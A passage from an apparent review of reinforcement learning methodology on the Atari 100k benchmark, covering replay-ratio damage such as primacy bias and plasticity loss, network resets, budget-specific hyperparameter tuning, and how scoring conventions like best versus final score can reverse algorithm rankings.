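Model errors should also matter less when an agent uses its model only to choose actions. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent tries it, fails, and collects the data that corrects the model. EfficientZero uses its model to search before each move, so it may not share SimPLe's weakness at larger budgets, although it also trains on values that come from its model.

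### Many updates on little data

The high replay ratios that help agents at small budgets can also damage the network. Researchers have described several kinds of damage and disagree about the cause.

Primacy bias is a tendency to overfit to the earliest experience, which was collected when the agent could barely play. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the buffer fills gradually, so the agent samples early steps more often than later ones. With uniform sampling, batches of 32 and one update per step, a step recorded at time i is sampled on average about 32 · ln(100,000 / i) times by step 100,000. That is 147 times for step 1,000, 22 times for step 50,000 and 0.3 times for step 99,000. At BBF's replay ratio of 8, each figure would be eight times as high.

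Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a second kind of damage, a fall in the network's effective rank. The last hidden layer of a Q-network describes each state with a list of numbers, often 512. The effective rank counts how many independent directions in this description the network uses. It is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of their total. If the singular values were 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the first three would make up 99.1% of the total, so the effective rank would be 3. When Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on a fixed set of Atari data, only 20 to 100 of the 512 directions remained in use.

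They then varied only the number of updates per environment step, in DQN on Atari and in agents for simulated control and a small grid world. More updates made the rank collapse sooner and lowered the scores. Further controls narrowed down the cause:

- The collapse persisted in the grid world when they started the network from scratch each time the targets changed, so a bad starting point was not to blame.
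- It persisted when the agent only evaluated a fixed policy.
- It disappeared when the network learned from complete observed returns, and so did not use its own estimates as targets.

These tests are strong evidence that the collapse happens because the agent learns from its own estimates. The evidence that the collapse lowers scores is less direct, though a penalty that kept the rank up did improve scores when the agent learned from fixed data.

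Loss of plasticity is the broader term for a network's declining ability to learn anything new. Bordne and Biedenkapp measure plasticity by adding random offsets to the network's current predictions, training the network briefly to fit the altered values, and recording the share of the initial error that the training removes. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The economics survey lists three ways plasticity can decline, which do not always occur together: neurons that no longer respond to any input, steadily growing weights, and the collapse in rank.

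### Periodic resets

The standard remedy is surprisingly crude. Every so often, the agent sets the last layers of its network back to random values and keeps its replay buffer. It plays badly for a while, then relearns from everything it has stored, including much better play than it had when it started. Schwarzer and colleagues credit the idea to Nikishin and colleagues in 2022. D'Oro and colleagues then added a partial reset of the earlier layers:

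new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · random weights

With α at 0.2, they raised the replay ratio to 16 without losing performance. BBF sets α to 0.5, which Schwarzer and colleagues found worked better, perhaps because larger networks need stronger correction. BBF resets every 40,000 updates, or about every 5,000 environment steps at a replay ratio of 8. It also uses weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and helped more at higher replay ratios.

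Resets help an agent that has already learned for a while, but the lead they give may not last, as SR-SPR's fading lead over SPR showed. Their timing also matters, because an agent that resets near the end of its budget has little time to recover. *AltNet* (2025) leaves it to future work to choose the reset frequency automatically based on the environment and the replay ratio.

*FIRE* (2026) compared methods of resetting a network at a high replay ratio on Asterix, BeamRider and DemonAttack. Every method started from the same saved network and buffer, so differences in earlier training could not affect the result. A method that balances keeping old knowledge against recovering plasticity, the ability to learn, beat the partial reset in all three games. Earlier work had found severe loss of plasticity in these games, so the gains may be smaller in others.

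Bordne and Biedenkapp tested SAC, a replay-based agent for continuous control, on three simulated bodies and added noise to its observations. They trained it for 1 million steps at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with five runs per setting. Resets every 200,000 steps improved scores on the two harder tasks, humanoid and quadruped, and the relative advantage of resets grew with the noise. Resets made no difference on the easier walker task.

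Plasticity fell most early in training. If the same holds in Atari, a small interaction budget does not avoid the problem. In the hardest settings, though, agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite Hussing and colleagues, who trace primacy bias to such early divergence, caused by initial data that cover too few actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test this mechanism directly, so their results show that resets help under noise but do not establish why.

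### Exploration fitted to a budget

An agent has to explore to learn which actions are best, and how much it should explore depends on the length of training. ε-greedy agents usually start with random play and lower ε on a fixed schedule. Suppose ε falls evenly from 1 to 0.01 over 250,000 steps. In a run of 50 million steps, the decline takes up 0.5% of training. In Atari 100k, the run would end with ε still at 0.60, and about 80,000 of the agent's 100,000 actions would have been random. An algorithm that ranks high after 50 million steps could rank low at 100,000 for this reason alone.

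A schedule fitted to 100,000 steps has the opposite weakness, too little exploration. Kaiser and colleagues attribute to this the low final score of the PPO agent that continued from SimPLe's policy. The experiment is informative because the agent continued training in the real game, where errors in SimPLe's model could not affect it directly. But the agents also had different starting weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration. A direct test would restore the random actions without changing the starting weights.

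Rainbow explores by adding noise inside the network instead of using ε-greedy play. Schwarzer and colleagues removed this noise from BBF because it did not improve performance. They suggest that it may have made the agent explore too much or made training less stable, but did not test which explanation was correct.

The amount of exploration may also affect how well the network can keep learning. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that when PPO agents add random noise to continuous actions, the size of the noise significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses, though they write that the causes of the loss are still not clearly identified. If the same is true of Atari agents, an exploration schedule built for a small budget could change both the data an agent collects later and its ability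 to learn from them.

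## Tuning an algorithm to a budget

Target length, replay ratio and the exploration schedule are all hyperparameters, so settings alone can make two learning curves cross. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, trained PPO on a simulated task with default settings and with three variants, each changing one hyperparameter. After 2.5 million steps the scores were far apart. The variant with a different learning rate and the one with a different discount factor were still improving then, so a longer run might have ranked the four differently.

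It is therefore unclear what a benchmark ranks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes partially specified algorithms, which leave some hyperparameters open, from fully specified ones, which fix every value. DQN and Rainbow are partially specified. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. An algorithm needs a value for every hyperparameter before it can play a game, so a benchmark always compares particular choices of settings.

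A researcher who knows the budget in advance can tune each algorithm's settings for it and compare algorithms after that tuning. One who may have to stop early or train for longer needs a single set of settings that works wherever training ends. The same algorithms can rank differently in these two cases.

### Rainbow against SimPLe

The clearest case is the comparison that introduced Atari 100k. To give SimPLe a strong baseline, Kaiser and colleagues tested 96 combinations of five Rainbow hyperparameters. They trained five agents with each combination on Pong for up to 1 million steps and kept the combination with the best average. SimPLe then beat the tuned Rainbow in 20 of 26 games at 100,000 steps.

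The search used one game and ten times the benchmark's budget. On Pong, the chosen agent scored 20.6 after 1 million steps, close to the maximum of 21, but −19.5 after 100,000 steps, barely better than random play. The five winning values are also Rainbow's usual values for runs of 50 million steps, so the "highly tuned" baseline was the same as the standard agent in those five settings.

Kacper Kielak objected to this baseline in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*. He argued that simulated data can contain at most as much information as the real data the model learned from, but that each simulated step gives the agent another chance to update. By his count, SimPLe takes at least 126 steps, simulated and real together, for every real one. An agent that updates once every four steps, as DQN does, would then make 31.5 updates per real step, while the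 Rainbow baseline made 0.25. The 31.5 figure is only a rough equivalent because SimPLe trains with PPO, but the gap is large.

To test the idea, Kielak raised Rainbow's replay ratio from 0.25 to 8 and called the result Overtrained Rainbow, which is the OTRainbow of the earlier comparisons. OTRainbow and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its biggest gain in efficiency, OTRainbow scored 25.0 and SimPLe 16.7. OTRainbow's median human-normalised score was about 20% against SimPLe's 10%, but SimPLe had the higher mean, about 37% against 29%, because of two games, Boxing and Crazy Climber. OTRainbow finished its 100,000 steps within a day on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

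Kielak found a similar pattern at a larger budget. Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes backward, had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games after 2.5 million steps. When Kielak let DQN update at every step, Episodic Backward Update beat it in only 14 of the 25 games.

These results support the argument but don't fully isolate the effect of the added updates, because Kielak also shortened OTRainbow's decline in random exploration to 50,000 steps and refreshed its target network more often. Both changes suit a short run at any replay ratio.

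### Data-Efficient Rainbow

Van Hasselt and colleagues had reached much the same result in 2019 with their own version, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER). They updated the network at every step instead of every fourth, added up 20 rewards in the target instead of 3, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. They also shrank the network from three convolutional layers to two and from 512 hidden units to 256, and raised the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.0001. They did not tune DER exhaustively and expected further tuning to improve it.

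DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it won 17 of the 26 games, though their table of scores shows 16. They took SimPLe's scores from its first preprint, and Kaiser and colleagues later improved them. Against the improved scores, DER won 13 games and lost 13.

| Version of Rainbow | Tuned for | Updates per step | Rewards in target | Steps before learning | Wins against SimPLe |
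|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | 1 million steps | 0.25 | 3 | 20,000 | 6 of 26 |
| OTRainbow | 100,000 steps | 8 | 3 | 20,000 | 13 of 26 |
| DER | 100,000 steps | 1 | 20 | 1,600 | 13 of 26 |

The table slightly overstates how alike the agents are, because DER is the full Rainbow and the other two use Dopamine's simplified version.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also changed DER's settings one at a time, which gives cleaner evidence than Kielak's experiment. Going back to one update every four steps lowered scores more than any change they made to the length of the targets. They then kept one update every four steps but made each batch four times larger, so that the agent replayed the same number of records as DER. It still scored significantly lower, so at this budget replaying more data per update did not make up for making fewer updates.

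OTRainbow and DER both tie with SimPLe, but their scores differ widely in some games. In Pong, OTRainbow scored 1.3 and DER −19.3, while in Road Runner, OTRainbow scored 2,697 and DER 9,600. DER scored higher than OTRainbow in 14 games and lower in 12. Even at a single budget, Rainbow's score in a given game depends on how it is tuned.

### When should a learned model help?

DER's result fits the view of van Hasselt and colleagues that a model adds little to replay if it only predicts next steps from stored states. They expect a model to be more useful for choosing a move by looking ahead from the current state, which replay cannot do because that exact state is rarely in the buffer.

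They add that learning from invented steps can be unstable. In their example, a single weight w sets the estimated values of two states, which are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. Suppose nine in ten of the sampled states are state 1, but the model predicts state 2 as the next state nine times in ten. With γ at 0.99, the average target is 0.99 · (0.1 · w + 0.9 · 2w), or 1.88w. Updates to state 1 pull w up towards 1.88w, while the rarer updates to state 2 pull it down only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by about 8% per update on average and diverges.

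If the sampled states matched the model's predictions, with state 2 drawn nine times in ten, w would shrink to 0, the correct value. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole stored episodes is stable in this way, at least for estimates that are weighted sums of features. They acknowledge that SimPLe was stable enough to do well in practice.

Later results only partly support the hypothesis. EfficientZero, which does look ahead, did far better than SimPLe, but BBF roughly matched EfficientZero without using a model.

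### Do good settings carry over to a larger budget?

The Rainbow example covers only one algorithm. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested two, DER and DrQ(ε), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They varied 12 hyperparameters and trained each version five times on each of the 26 games, for about 108,000 runs in all. They compared results at 100,000 steps with results at 10 million steps (40 million frames).

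The Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score measures how much the order of a hyperparameter's values changes between settings. When budgets are compared, the values are ranked at each budget by the agent's performance, and values whose confidence intervals overlap share an average rank. For each value, the difference between its highest and lowest rank is divided by the number of values minus one. The THC score is the average of these results, so 0 means the order stayed the same and 1 is the maximum.

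Here is an invented example with three values, X, Y and Z. At 100,000 steps, X and Y have overlapping intervals and both beat Z. At 40 million frames, Z is clearly best, then X, then Y.

| Value | Rank at 100,000 steps | Rank at 40 million frames | Difference | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Y | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

The THC score is the average of the last column, 0.67, which suggests that a researcher should retune this hyperparameter when the budget changes. The score uses only ranks, so a tiny reversal outside the error bars counts as much as a huge one. It can also be low because there were too few runs, since values with wide, overlapping intervals share a rank and so look consistent.

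Settings that worked for DER mostly worked for DrQ(ε) too, with THC scores below 0.5, but settings that worked at one budget mostly did not work at another. The two most important hyperparameters to retune were the update period, which is the number of steps between updates, and Adam's epsilon. Adam, the standard method for adjusting network weights, divides each adjustment by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. Epsilon is a small constant in the divisor that prevents division by numbers close to zero. Its importance was a surprise because few researchers tune it.

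| Hyperparameter | At 100,000 steps | At 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's epsilon | Below 0.00015 is best | 0.015 is best |
| Update period | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 is far better than 1 |
| Width of the convolutional layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
| Layer normalisation in the dense layers | Worse than none | Best option |
| Rewards in the target | About 10 is best | Fewer is better, as low as 1 for DER |

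The results for update period and target length fit what is known about overfitting from many updates and noise in long targets. The layer width results fit poorly with the idea that small models do best when data is scarce, since the narrowest network was worst at the small budget and best at the large one.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time, so the table gives the best value of each with the others held at defaults that suit 100,000 steps. A full search at 40 million frames might find a different combination, but the basic finding would probably hold, because several values went from worst to best.

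### The steps spent on tuning

An interaction budget of 100,000 steps covers one training run. A researcher who tries 20 settings on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with five runs each, needs 2,600 runs and 260 million environment steps, or 10 million steps per game. That is about a week of play in each game, a fifth of what an agent gets in the high-data regime, though the final score may be reported as the result of two hours of play.

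Published searches can be larger. Kaiser and colleagues' search for a Rainbow baseline used 480 million steps on Pong alone if they ran all 96 combinations to the end. Obando-Ceron and colleagues' 108,000 runs used at least 10.8 billion steps, counting each as a short run of 100,000 steps.

Tuning needs to be done only once if the settings it finds also suit new games. The usual defence of tuning assumes that they do, so that anyone can then train the agent on a new game with 100,000 steps. But THC scores were highest between games, which means that the best settings varied most from one game to another. For DrQ(ε) at 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst in almost every other game. In Gopher, DER's score rose about 28-fold when the target used one reward instead of ten. Researchers can test more fairly whether a tuned agent learns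 quickly by running it on a game they did not use for tuning, as Schwarzer and colleagues did when they ran BBF on games outside the 26.

The problem is clearest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and its interaction budget is zero. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that many papers in this field still pick hyperparameters by running trained agents in the real environment, and rarely report how often they do so. The reported scores then reflect the amount of tuning as well as the algorithm.

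### Equal tuning for every baseline

One remedy is to tune all the competitors. Bista calls a baseline strong only if it has had at least as much tuning and computation as the new method, and recommends that papers state their tuning budget. For a sample-limited benchmark, competitors should also be tuned at the interaction budget used in the test, which would have ruled out choosing Rainbow's settings at 1 million steps. Tuning would not help with a competitor left out of the comparison, such as the plain dueling network.

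*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) shows that tuning algorithms equally can change their rankings. The study trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded play, including Atari sets of 100,000 states per game. With the published settings, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL on 49 shared datasets. After tuning, IQL did better on both the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from an expert's score. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often comes near the bottom of published rankings but was much more competitive once tuned. Part of the change may come from software, because the tuned agents and the reference agents mostly ran on different code.

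This took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about 114 years on one GPU. Atari would also require a lot of compute: Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed 2 to 4 hours per run at 100,000 steps, so the 2,600 runs above would take 5,200 to 10,400 GPU-hours per algorithm. At 40 million frames, the same search would take one GPU 7 to 14 years. Requiring such a search for every baseline would restrict this research to a few well-funded groups.

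Equal tuning is also hard to define. Giving each algorithm the same number of trials favours the one with fewer hyperparameters. Trying two alternatives to each default, one at a time, takes 33 settings for DQN's 16 hyperparameters and 51 for Rainbow's 25, and the gap would be far larger in a search over combinations. Giving each algorithm the same number of GPU-hours favours the one that needs the least compute per run. In either case, researchers have to choose the range of values to search, and they usually know their own algorithm best. An old algorithm may also have benefited from years of tuning by other people, which nobody can count.

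Tuning every algorithm equally is probably impossible, but roughly equal tuning would catch the worst cases. OTRainbow and DER each overturned SimPLe's 20-to-6 lead with a few changes. A short search at the right budget that included the update period and the target length would probably have done the same.

### Tuning on separate games

A remedy that takes fewer runs is to tune on a few games and test on others, which also keeps the test games out of the search. Researchers commonly tune on three to five games before running the full set, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues think this is not rigorous enough because the best settings differ so much from game to game. Settings chosen on Gopher, for example, could perform poorly on almost every other game.

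A larger tuning set would reduce this risk. Researchers could tune on the 29 extra games that Schwarzer and colleagues used and test on the usual 26. The total number of steps would be about the same as before, but the test scores would no longer benefit from settings picked on the test games. Researchers would still need to tune at the right budget.

### Reporting sensitivity

The third remedy is to accept that tuning will be unequal and report how much each algorithm depends on it. Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's sensitivity as its average score when tuned separately for each environment, minus its average score with the best single setting for all of them. Suppose an algorithm with three possible settings is tested on two games. The first setting scores 1.0 and 0.2, the second 0.3 and 0.9, and the third 0.7 in both. The algorithm averages 0.95 when tuned per game and 0.7 with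 the best single setting, the third, so its sensitivity is 0.25.

The researchers used this method to test PPO on controlling simulated bodies, with several kinds of normalisation, which rescale the numbers the network learns from. The experiment took 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion environment steps. The kinds of normalisation that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to its settings, contrary to the common view that normalisation makes an algorithm easier to tune. Some apparent improvements to algorithms may therefore come partly from a greater reliance on tuning.

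The same measure would work with budgets in place of environments. An algorithm that needed different settings at 100,000 and 10 million steps would be highly sensitive to the budget, and its rank at either budget would be a poor guide to how an agent with fixed settings performs. Nobody seems to have published such figures for Atari, where simulating 13 trillion steps would take far too long.

Jackson and colleagues propose a cheaper report, which treats tuning interactions as a budget of their own. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, the same for every dataset. The procedure then has two stages:

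1. They draw settings at random from the range, train an agent with each (20 agents per algorithm in their tests), and record the agents' scores over many episodes.
2. They simulate a researcher who has eight of these agents and can afford N test episodes. A standard rule for balancing exploration and reward decides which agent plays each episode, and the researcher ends up with the one that looks best. The result is that agent's true average score.

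Repeating the second stage 500 times gives a curve of expected score against N. This needs no further training because the simulated episodes come from the recorded scores.

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this procedure for its method, BGP, on a maze task.

| Test episodes spent on tuning | 1 | 5 | 13 | 35 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
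| Success rate | 65% | 71% | 76% | 80% | 83% | 84% |

One arbitrary setting beat three baselines tuned for the task, which reached 53%, 42% and 39%. A paper that reported only the 84% would not have shown how much tuning the last 19 points took. But the curve depends on the range of settings the researchers chose. If they had narrowed that range after earlier experiments on the same maze, even the first point would include some uncounted tuning.

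## Final score, best score and the whole learning curve

Two research groups can train the same agent with the same settings and budget and still report different scores, because they can reduce a learning curve to one number in different ways. Researchers use five main methods.

- The score after learning stops is an average over test episodes that the agent plays with its policy frozen. It describes the policy at the end of the budget and leaves out how the agent got there.
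- The best score is the highest result from tests that researchers run at intervals during training. It records the peak, but not when the peak came or whether the agent stayed there.
- The area under the learning curve, divided by the length of training, is the agent's average score over the whole run. It rewards fast learning but ignores the order of the scores, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8.
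- The average of the last episodes during training needs no separate test. It includes the cost of any exploration still going on, and leaves out everything earlier.
- The number of steps needed to reach a set score measures speed directly. It ignores whatever happens after the agent reaches that score.

### One pair of curves, different winners

Suppose researchers test two agents every 20,000 steps and get these human-normalised scores.

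| Environment steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A learns fast and then gets worse, while B improves steadily. The winner depends on the convention.

| Convention | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after learning stops | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Best score | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
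| Average over the run | 0.62 | 0.40 | A |
| Average of the last two tests | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| Steps to reach 0.70 | 60,000 | 100,000 | A |

The fourth row approximates an average over the last episodes, and its result depends on the window length. If the window covered the last three tests, A would win by 0.73 to 0.57.

The convention also affects when the ranking reverses. Suppose both agents train for longer and stay at their last scores, 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B. By current score, B overtook A at about 90,000 steps. By average score over the run, B takes the lead only at 220,000 steps, because it has to make up for its slow start. By best score, B never overtakes A.

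*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, shows the same effect. It compared PPO on 49 Atari games with a simpler agent, A2C, and with ACER, which adjusts its policy directly, as PPO does, but also learns from a replay buffer. Each agent had 10 million steps per game, and the scores are averages of three runs. The table gives the number of games each agent won.

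| Scoring rule | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows come from the same runs, so the winner changes only because of the scoring rule. PPO learned faster in most games, but ACER finished higher in most. The lower row shows which agent is better at 10 million steps, while the upper row also includes how the agents did at every smaller budget.

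This mixing is deliberate when the aim is to measure sample efficiency. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) averages scores over evenly spaced tests for this purpose, and argues that a final score can hide differences in speed and stability. If the best policy's score is fixed, a higher average score means lower regret.

### What the best score hides

Reporting the best score became common in Atari research through the 2015 work on DQN. Mnih and colleagues tested the agent regularly during training, picked the best policy, and then measured it in further episodes without learning. Machado and colleagues object that the best score across training is biased upwards and hides instability.

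The best score is biased upward because the highest of several noisy test results is partly due to luck. If an agent has a 50% chance of success in every episode throughout training, and researchers test it 20 times with 100 episodes each, the best of the 20 results will be about 59% on average. A second, independent test of the chosen policy removes this bias.

However, it does not reveal a collapse. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, which estimates values as weighted sums of hand-designed screen features. The two agents scored as follows in Centipede.

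| Frames | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

The Sarsa agent's best score is five times DQN's, but at the end of training DQN's score is more than twice the Sarsa agent's. The area under the learning curve also favours the Sarsa agent, which Machado and colleagues consider a flaw in that measure as well as in the best score.

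The Sarsa agent scored lower at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 10% of the 60 games, and the drop was statistically significant in three. DQN's average score in Breakout also fell, from 75 at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million.

A plot can also hide a collapse. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016), which introduced ACER, plots the highest median score each agent has reached by each point in training, so its curves cannot go down even when performance does. Agent A's curve would be 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90.

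In robot simulations, *BiGym 2.0* (2026) compares the score of each run's best checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent, with the average score of its last five. The best checkpoint scored higher by 5.5 percentage points on average for the most stable method and by 13.6 for the least stable. Part of this gap is selection bias, since each best checkpoint was the highest of about 20, but part is real decline. On a dishwasher-closing task, the least stable method peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%.

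### When is the best policy the right one to report?

There is a reasonable case for scoring an agent by its best policy, because anyone who trains an agent in order to use it can save copies during training and keep the best. The last policy may therefore understate what the training achieved. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 runs per task. They estimated the true score of every policy PPO passed through by playing 500 episodes with each, then compared three rules for choosing a policy: keep the last one, the one that scored best in recent training episodes, or the one that did best in separate test episodes.

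The study measured a run's decline as its drop from its best score, divided by the gap between that best score and its average so far. A run that has fallen to its average or below counts as fully declined, as agent A does at 100,000 steps. Separate testing found a better policy than the last one in 66% of cases with little decline, 95% with moderate decline and 100% with severe decline. Choosing a policy by its training episodes did only slightly better than keeping the last one. The last policy was still usually a good choice, because severe decline was uncommon.

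In these experiments, separate testing added about 20% to the play used for learning. Test episodes can safely be left out of the interaction budget when they only measure the agent, but tests used to choose the policy affect the result, so they should arguably count. Echevarrieta and colleagues account for the extra play by comparing the chosen policy with the best one the agent could have found if it had spent the testing time on learning. Separate testing was still worthwhile by that standard. Their results cover a single algorithm and no Atari games.

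### Scoring the agent while it learns

The first ALE benchmarks scored agents after learning had stopped. Machado and colleagues point out that under this rule an agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then score well by switching to its best behaviour for the test.

How much an agent's performance during training should count depends on the use. If mistakes during training have no consequences, as in a simulator, only the final policy matters. If the agent has to work while it learns, playing badly for its whole budget is a serious loss for its owner. Machado and colleagues have the second case in mind, since they want agents that keep improving with experience.

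Machado et al. (2018) propose reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, measured when the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent whose performance collapses during training will score poorly at the later points, and an agent that explores too much will score poorly at all of them. In their own DQN runs, they lowered the final rate of random actions to 1% because the protocol has no separate test phase.

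The four points also allow comparisons at several budgets without new runs, which final scores alone would not allow. DQN beat the Sarsa agent in fewer than 20% of the games at 10 million frames, but the two were comparable at 100 million.

The proposal works better for long runs than short ones. Machado and colleagues limit an episode to five minutes, or 18,000 frames, so 100 episodes can take up to 1.8 million frames. That is 0.9% of a run of 200 million frames but 18% of a run of 10 million. The whole budget of Atari 100k is 400,000 frames, enough for 100 episodes only if they average 67 seconds or less. This is a practical reason to test Atari 100k agents after training.

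The convention is still used for long runs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) has no separate test phase and averages the scores from the final 10% of 200 million frames. It also reports the area under the curve, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on which measure is used. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that researchers usually rank algorithms by simply comparing final aggregate scores, and recommends that they state how an experiment's length relates to their research question.

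### Fixing the score and counting the steps

One can also compare algorithms by how many samples they need to reach a given score, whereas the other conventions compare scores at a fixed budget. Dorner (2021) used this approach in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* to measure how fast the field was improving. If an algorithm needs S samples to reach the score, its sample efficiency is 1/S.

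Dorner's main reason is that steps are easier to interpret than scores. An agent that needs twice as many steps to reach the same score is half as efficient, but an agent that scores twice as high may not play twice as well. Fixing the score also separates gains from better algorithms from gains from longer training. The largest Atari experiments grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion by 2020. Over that period, the best median score doubled about every 12 months without a limit on frames, and about every 23 months at 200 million frames. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from training on more frames.

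To measure sample efficiency at a fixed score, Dorner used published learning curves to find how many frames each algorithm needed to match the median score of an older one. The doubling time for sample efficiency depended on which older algorithm's score was the target.

| Score to match | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling network | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

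Ranking algorithms by their score after a fixed number of frames can give a different order from ranking them by how quickly they reach a given score. LASER, for example, was strong at 200 million frames, but its learning curve was unusually straight, so it reached the older scores no faster than earlier algorithms had.

Rankings can still reverse when algorithms are compared by the number of steps they need to reach a fixed score. The ranking then depends on the chosen score, just as it depends on the chosen budget when the budget is fixed. In the earlier example, the curves of the fast and slow learners cross at a score of 0.75. The fast learner reaches 0.5 after 100,000 steps and the slow one after about 186,000. Only the slow learner reaches 1.5, after 780,000 steps.

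The main weakness of this approach is that some agents never reach the target. If a run ends below the target, researchers know only that the agent needs more steps than it had. Leaving such runs out makes an unreliable agent look fast. For example, if four of an agent's ten runs reach the target in 50,000 steps and the other six never do, an average over only the successful runs ranks it above an agent that reaches the target in 80,000 steps every time. Dorner's study could include only algorithms with usable curves that reached the target, and it left out one paper on control tasks partly because its results were far from the scores in question.

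Noise is another problem, since a single lucky test can cross the threshold. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, deals with both problems. It counts a task as learned only after two consecutive tests above the threshold, and records the step of the later test. Runs that never meet this condition are recorded as not having learned the task. With a threshold of 0.70, agent A learns the task at 80,000 steps. Agent B has the better final score but fails, because only its last test reaches the threshold.

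Dorner's data also mixed conventions for reporting scores. The published learning curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the same papers, and the gap was too consistent to be noise. The gap was second largest for DQN, the oldest algorithm, so later progress may have looked faster than it was.

### Mixed conventions on Atari 100k

Mixing scoring conventions is most misleading when a paper scores its own agent by one rule and copies a competing agent's score that was calculated by another. Agarwal and colleagues found this in two well-known results on Atari 100k.

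CURL's published score was the highest of 10 evaluations during training. It looked like an improvement over its main competitor, DER, which had a lower published median. But when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it scored far above CURL. They also scored both agents at the end of training, over 100 runs per game, and the evidence strongly favoured DER. The scoring rule had a larger effect than the real difference between the agents, and it reversed their ranking.

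The other case is SUNRISE, which trains several networks together. Its published score used the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect, so all eight settings were identical. DER's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's lead.

Some researchers defend taking the maximum over runs by arguing that a user could also train several times and keep the best agent. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training N times and keeping the best is a different algorithm, which itself needs repeated trials to evaluate. It also has a larger budget. SUNRISE's procedure used 24 runs per game, or 2.4 million steps, but its score appeared in comparisons at 100,000 steps.

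Smaller details of the test, such as how often the agent acts at random, also matter. The DrQ code chose random actions 5% of the time during tests, while the usual rate is 0.1%. DrQ(ε), which appears in several of the experiments above, is DrQ with the usual rates of random actions in training and testing.

Such mismatches still occur. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists published Atari 100k scores next to its own and warns that they may come from different evaluation protocols. In robot learning, *CuraEval* (2026) reports that a method for selecting training data scored 86.7% on one task, compared with 76.7% for using all the data, when the score was taken from the best checkpoint. With the final checkpoint and more test episodes, the method scored 79.5% and using all the data scored 80.5%. Several parts of the protocol changed at once, so the switch from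 best to final checkpoint may explain only part of the reversal.

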